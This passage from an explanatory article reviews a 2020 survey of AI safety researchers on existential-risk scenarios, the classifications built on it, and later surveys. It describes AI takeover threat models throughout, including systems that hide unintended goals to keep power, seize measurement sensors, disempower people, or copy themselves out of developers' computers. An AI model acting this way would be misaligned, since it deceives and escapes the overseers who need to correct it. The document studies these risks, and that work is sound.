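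The full paper does not appear to have been published. In June 2021 the authors said they might release the complete results later, and meanwhile offered them to people who explained why they wanted them. The 2021 annual report of GovAI, a research organisation where Carlier was head of strategy, lists the 2020 survey as a forum post under essays and other public work, rather than in its section for survey papers. When AI Impacts compiled its list of AI risk surveys in May 2023, its entry for the survey still used the wording of the public summary.

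## How researchers used the survey and what later work found

In a survey published a week before the results of the 2020 survey, Bensinger asked how large the risk from AI was, but not what form it would take. He invited about 117 people, and 44 replied. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did not do enough technical AI safety research, and a 30% chance that this would happen because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Bensinger had predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would put a risk much like the first one above 10%. Of the 19 respondents who fitted that description, 11 did.

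Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised both surveys for his *Alignment Newsletter*, thought the disagreement over scenarios was one more reason not to take Bensinger's figures too seriously. The disagreement does make the total risk less certain, but the true figure could be higher as well as lower. Suppose two researchers both put the total risk at 30%, one because of "Superintelligence" and the other because of the influence-seeking scenario, and each thinks the other's scenario is very unlikely. Their matching totals do little to confirm each other. If each is right about the scenario they fear and wrong to dismiss the other's, the total is closer to 60%.

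### What readers concluded

Scott Alexander was surprised that respondents had not rated war and misuse above the other scenarios. In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, he argued that even if the more speculative scenarios are entirely correct, people could use AI to destroy themselves before any of them happened. This argument depends on how often such a disaster would be existential. If a war killed hundreds of millions of people but the survivors rebuilt, AI takeover could still happen later. A misaligned system that had taken control would still be there to prevent a recovery, which may be why many respondents gave takeover a large share of the risk even if they expected wars and terrorism sooner.

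Alexander also concluded that even people who work on aligning AI mostly see only about a 10% chance of human extinction from unaligned AI. The 10% was the median for all kinds of AI-caused existential catastrophe combined, including war, misuse and outcomes that people survive. If respondents understood the question, their median for extinction by unaligned AI was at most 10%, and probably well below it.

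Maxime Riché tried to draw practical advice from the results in March 2023. He matched each scenario to a field of work that might prevent it and compared the fields by the share of the risk they addressed. Taken at face value, the survey implied that work on partial or "naive" alignment was as important as work on the hardest version of the alignment problem, and that work on cooperation was only about half as important.

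In the discussion under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke doubted that the survey could support this. The respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and fields of work do not correspond neatly to scenarios. Better cooperation, for instance, would probably make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. Clarke also thought comparing specific plans would be much more useful than comparing whole fields.

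Riché replied that uncertainty was a reason to spread money and effort over several fields and to improve the estimates, but that people shouldn't ignore the estimates unless they had better information. He agreed that a more precise model would help with the matching, but defended broad comparisons because they take much less effort than detailed ones. He still asked whether alignment, governance, cooperation and the prevention of misuse were all within a factor of ten of each other in importance.

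The named scenarios are probably similarly important on the group's averages, since their means were so close. But someone who gives one scenario 70% and another 5% considers the first fourteen times as likely. Riché also asked only about importance, which he distinguished from how neglected a problem is and how easily people can make progress on it. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely, but an extra million dollars would remove a hundredth of the risk from one and only a thousandth of the risk from the other. Spending the money on the first would be ten times as effective.

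Ben Garfinkel, whose doubts about the classic arguments helped prompt the survey, seems to have used one of its results in 2022. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he argued that people should not give Eliezer Yudkowsky's probability of doom more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. For example, he wrote that Yudkowsky had treated the early arguments as close to decisive and, by his own recollection, put the chance of doom at around 50% while they still had large gaps. As further evidence, Garfinkel wrote that those arguments focused on a fairly specific scenario that most researchers now give less weight than when they entered the field. This matches the survey's finding that 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence".

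The finding gives Garfinkel only modest support. He said separately that many people in the field no longer found the arguments for a sudden rise in AI capabilities compelling, but the 69% figure can't be used to tell how many respondents had changed their minds for that reason. He added that his point was about Yudkowsky's confidence at the time, not necessarily that Yudkowsky was wrong.

A critic commented that the effective altruism community had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and thought this was much better evidence than anything in the post. Both observations can be true, because people can become more worried about AI in general while assigning a smaller share of the risk to the scenario that first worried them. Garfinkel suggested that a better, though still far from ideal, form of deference would give a lot of weight to the average view of people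 who have thought seriously about the subject. He warned that these people may be more likely than others to overestimate the risk.

### Sorting the scenarios

In September 2021, Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven accounts of AI takeover, including the survey's three. They found that three variables were enough to tell the accounts apart: whether AI capabilities jump suddenly or grow gradually, whether one system takes over or many do, and where the wrong goal comes from. The wrong goal can come from outer misalignment, in which training rewards the wrong thing and the system learns to pursue it, or from inner misalignment, in which the system learns a different goal from the one training rewarded.

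| Scenario | Progress | Systems that take over | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box (the survey's "Superintelligence") | Sudden | One | Outer or inner |
| Flash economy | Sudden | Many | Outer |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | Gradual | Many | Outer |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Gradual | Many | Outer |
| Production Web | Gradual | Many | Outer |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Gradual | Many | Inner |
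| Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage | Gradual | One | Outer or inner |

Three scenarios in the table have the same entries in every column. Clarke and Martin separated them by how far the training goal is from what people want. In part 1, the systems try to satisfy a wide range of measures, so it would be hard for them to kill everyone without making some of those measures look bad. Clarke and Martin thought there was perhaps an even chance that the systems would leave some humans alone. In "Another (outer) alignment failure story", also by Paul Christiano, the measures are easier to manipulate. The systems eventually take control of the sensors that produce the measurements, and kill or disempower anyone who could interfere. In Andrew Critch's "Production Web", AI-run industries simply maximise output until they have used up the water and oxygen that people need.

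The table also shows why some beliefs were hard to express in the survey. Daniel Kokotajlo's "soft takeoff" scenario ends with one AI defeating all opposition, as "Superintelligence" does, but only after AI has spread through the economy. A respondent who expected this had to interpret "quickly" in the survey's description loosely or choose "other scenarios". Two respondents could also agree that inner misalignment was the main danger but give very different answers because one expected a sudden jump and the other did not.

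Clarke widened the classification to all AI-related existential risk in *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* (2022), but called it a quick attempt that was not fully satisfying. One branch is misaligned, power-seeking AI. Another is technology that AI helps to develop or makes people more likely to use, such as an engineered pathogen. Clarke also listed three kinds of AI-enabled dystopia: a stable totalitarian state, a gradual loss of human values under competition, and a "lame" future in which people permanently lock in mediocre choices. The last two dystopias fit none of the survey's named scenarios, and neither does a branch in which powerful AI systems threaten to create large-scale suffering to get their way.

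Clarke's main change from the survey was to separate direct causes of catastrophe from factors that make one more likely. A nuclear war that humanity never recovers from is a direct cause. A smaller war can still contribute to a catastrophe by destroying the trust that countries need to deal with AI, even if someone else might attribute that catastrophe to misalignment. The boundaries between categories were still open to argument, and one commenter wanted to move stable authoritarianism from dystopia to long-term misuse.

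### Did researchers agree after all?

DeepMind's AGI safety team, which studies the risks of AI as capable as people across most tasks, was more hopeful in 2022. Its review of published threat models, *Clarifying AI X-risk*, suggested that alignment researchers may agree more than they appear to in their disputes. The team sorted the models by technical cause and by the path from that cause to catastrophe. The causes were specification gaming, where the feedback in training rewards the wrong behaviour, and goal misgeneralisation, where a system competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike its training. The path was either a misaligned system seeking power or complicated interactions among systems that people depend on and can't easily stop.

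Five of the models, including part 2 of *What failure looks like*, combined both causes with a power-seeking system, as did the team's own consensus model. In the consensus model, developers scale up existing methods and train the system further on human feedback. The system learns to make plans towards a goal nobody intended, and hides this because it would lose power if found out. Researchers struggle to see what is happening inside it, and important people do not understand the warnings they get.

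This does not contradict the survey, because the team asked a narrower question: which threat model was most likely if *misaligned* AI had caused an existential catastrophe. That excludes war and misuse. The team also focused on popular accounts in which the main problem is technical, rather than poor human decisions about how to use AI. Even complete agreement on their question would not settle whether takeover makes up 20% or 80% of the total risk.

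Within the takeover scenarios, the two results are compatible because the team used broader categories. Suppose one researcher gives 40% to "Superintelligence" and 10% to part 2, while another does the reverse. Their survey answers would differ by 30 points on both scenarios, but both could accept that a system with the wrong goal seeks power and hides it, and disagree only about how fast this happens and how many systems are involved. That would be real agreement, though it would be more useful for choosing technical research than for estimating how much warning governments will have.

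The team's evidence for agreement also came only from published arguments and a discussion among some of its members. Its companion post, *Threat Model Literature Review*, lists several gaps in part 2 of Christiano's account. Christiano does not specify which systems people will have automated or how they will fail, which makes it hard to judge the chance of a cascade. Governments might require humans to keep making military decisions. Deception would score well in training, but it is unclear why training would find that strategy. Someone who regularly used the team's classification in talks later endorsed it again, but remained uncertain how likely the deceptive part was in large language models.

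### Categories and scenarios since 2025

Researchers have continued to propose new classifications. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists schemes that divide the risks by timing, by how advanced the AI is, by whether humans or machines act, and by whether the catastrophe is decisive or accumulates slowly. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses four groups: misuse, in which a user tells the AI to do harm; misalignment, in which the AI knowingly does something its developer did not intend; mistakes, in which the AI causes harm without realising it; and structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people and systems, no single one of which is at fault.

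Each group is meant to bring together risks that similar precautions can reduce. Google DeepMind concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It sets mistakes aside because it expects severe harm from them to be much less likely, and structural risks because each one often needs its own solution. Part 1 of *What failure looks like* is difficult to place in a single group, since the systems have the wrong goals but competition stops people from correcting them. Risks from different groups can also combine, for example if a misaligned AI recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers.

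*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a way to make the probabilities add up even when causes mix. It divides existential outcomes by whether a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI happens along the way:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without the catastrophe)

Q is the chance of avoiding every existential outcome once the catastrophe has happened. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% and Q is 75%, the first part is 20% × 25%, or 5%. If there is also a 3% chance of permanent disempowerment without any such catastrophe, the total is 8%. Unlike the survey's scenarios, the two parts cannot overlap. However, the formula does not divide the risk by cause, because misalignment, misuse, careless organisations and competition can all contribute to both parts.

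The second part of the formula covers a possibility that writers have developed in much more detail since the survey. Jan Kulveit and colleagues' "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) is closest to part 1 of *What failure looks like*. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes how human influence over important social systems wears away as AI outperforms experts in one connected field after another. The critique notes that gradual accounts assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. This is a substantial assumption, because people may resist losing power, and a serious disruption could also halt AI progress.

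Other scenarios from 2025 build on different options in the survey. "AI 2027", by Kokotajlo, Alexander and three others, describes automated AI research rapidly increasing AI capabilities. It is closest to "Superintelligence", though it takes place amid a race between the United States and China. "AI-Enabled Coups", by Tom Davidson and colleagues, develops the misuse scenario, describing how a small group could seize a state with AI systems loyal to it. In 2021, specialists asked for more detail on neglected scenarios, and they now have it for at least three of the five. It is unknown whether this detail has brought their probability estimates closer together.

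### Later surveys

No survey published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked AI safety researchers to divide existential risk among competing pathways, as the 2020 survey did. The most relevant surveys polled different groups, asked different questions, or both.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and got 111 responses. Respondents rated their familiarity with technical terms and their agreement with nine statements, read one of four short passages, and rated the statements again. Field found two clusters of belief. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs". People in the other saw future AI as an agent that might resist control. Still, 77% of all respondents agreed that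 technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would seek the same things, such as self-preservation. Those who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The passages also changed opinions very little, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test of this explanation.

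The survey has very little data on safety researchers. They made up 9.3% of respondents, and the published percentages for each occupation fit a total of 86 people, which would mean eight safety researchers. But the group's average ratings are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. The safety researchers strongly rejected the idea that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, with an average rating of 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.93 for academics. The averages were much closer on whether advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation, at 3.71 for safety researchers and 3.35 for academics.

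In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed a far larger survey, which asked about worries instead of probabilities and collected 4,260 responses from AI researchers in mid-2024. When asked what one thing worried them most, only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% gave answers about alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at nearly 11%. This shows that the 2020 respondents had unusual priorities, but not that they ranked the scenarios wrongly, because a researcher whose main worry is misinformation could still think that AI takeover would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

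*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method that Clarke had recommended. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. If organisations and governments carried on as usual, the experts estimated a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm within five years from AI with dangerous capabilities, and a 16.6% chance from competition between developers or states. The uncertainty ranges for the two estimates overlap, and both risks had the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5.

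"Catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of an existential catastrophe. The rating for the top category, dangerous capabilities, also cannot be used to answer the survey's main question, because Saeri and colleagues define these as capabilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. An expert could have rated the category highly for fear of either a takeover or terrorists.

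The closest thing to a new poll of the field's specialists came in February 2026, before a summit for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk. The organisers asked attendees whether various risks should receive more or fewer resources, and 59 let them publish their answers. Forty-three wanted more resources for the risk of people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. For takeover by misaligned AI, the average answer slightly favoured fewer resources (−0.14 on a scale from −2 to 2). People who expected highly capable AI to arrive after 2032 accounted for almost all of that preference for fewer resources.

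The attendees may still have thought misaligned AI was the larger danger, since someone can attribute most of the risk to it and still believe that work on it already gets enough money. One commenter also pointed out that the organisers had invited people with broadly similar views, and that widely read memos at the event had promoted work on human takeover. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

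Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked the question most similar to the 2020 one, but surveyed 241 language models instead of people. The question was what the most likely primary cause would be if AI led to human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. The options were loss of control over AI, competitive pressure, organisational failure and malicious use. Loss of control received 88% of the answers, competitive pressure 10%, and malicious use almost none.

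The format could explain much of why this result looks far more decisive than the 50% that the median researcher gave to AI takeover. If 75 people each gave 50% to takeover, 25% to war and misuse together, and 25% to everything else, all of them would name takeover when forced to choose one cause. Kauk also combined all forms of lost control into one option, while the survey had split them into three. The answers are not independent evidence either, because the models learned from what people have written, and 18% of their explanations mentioned experts, surveys or forecasts. Kauk warns that AI systems may therefore give users the impression of a consensus that does not exist among humans.
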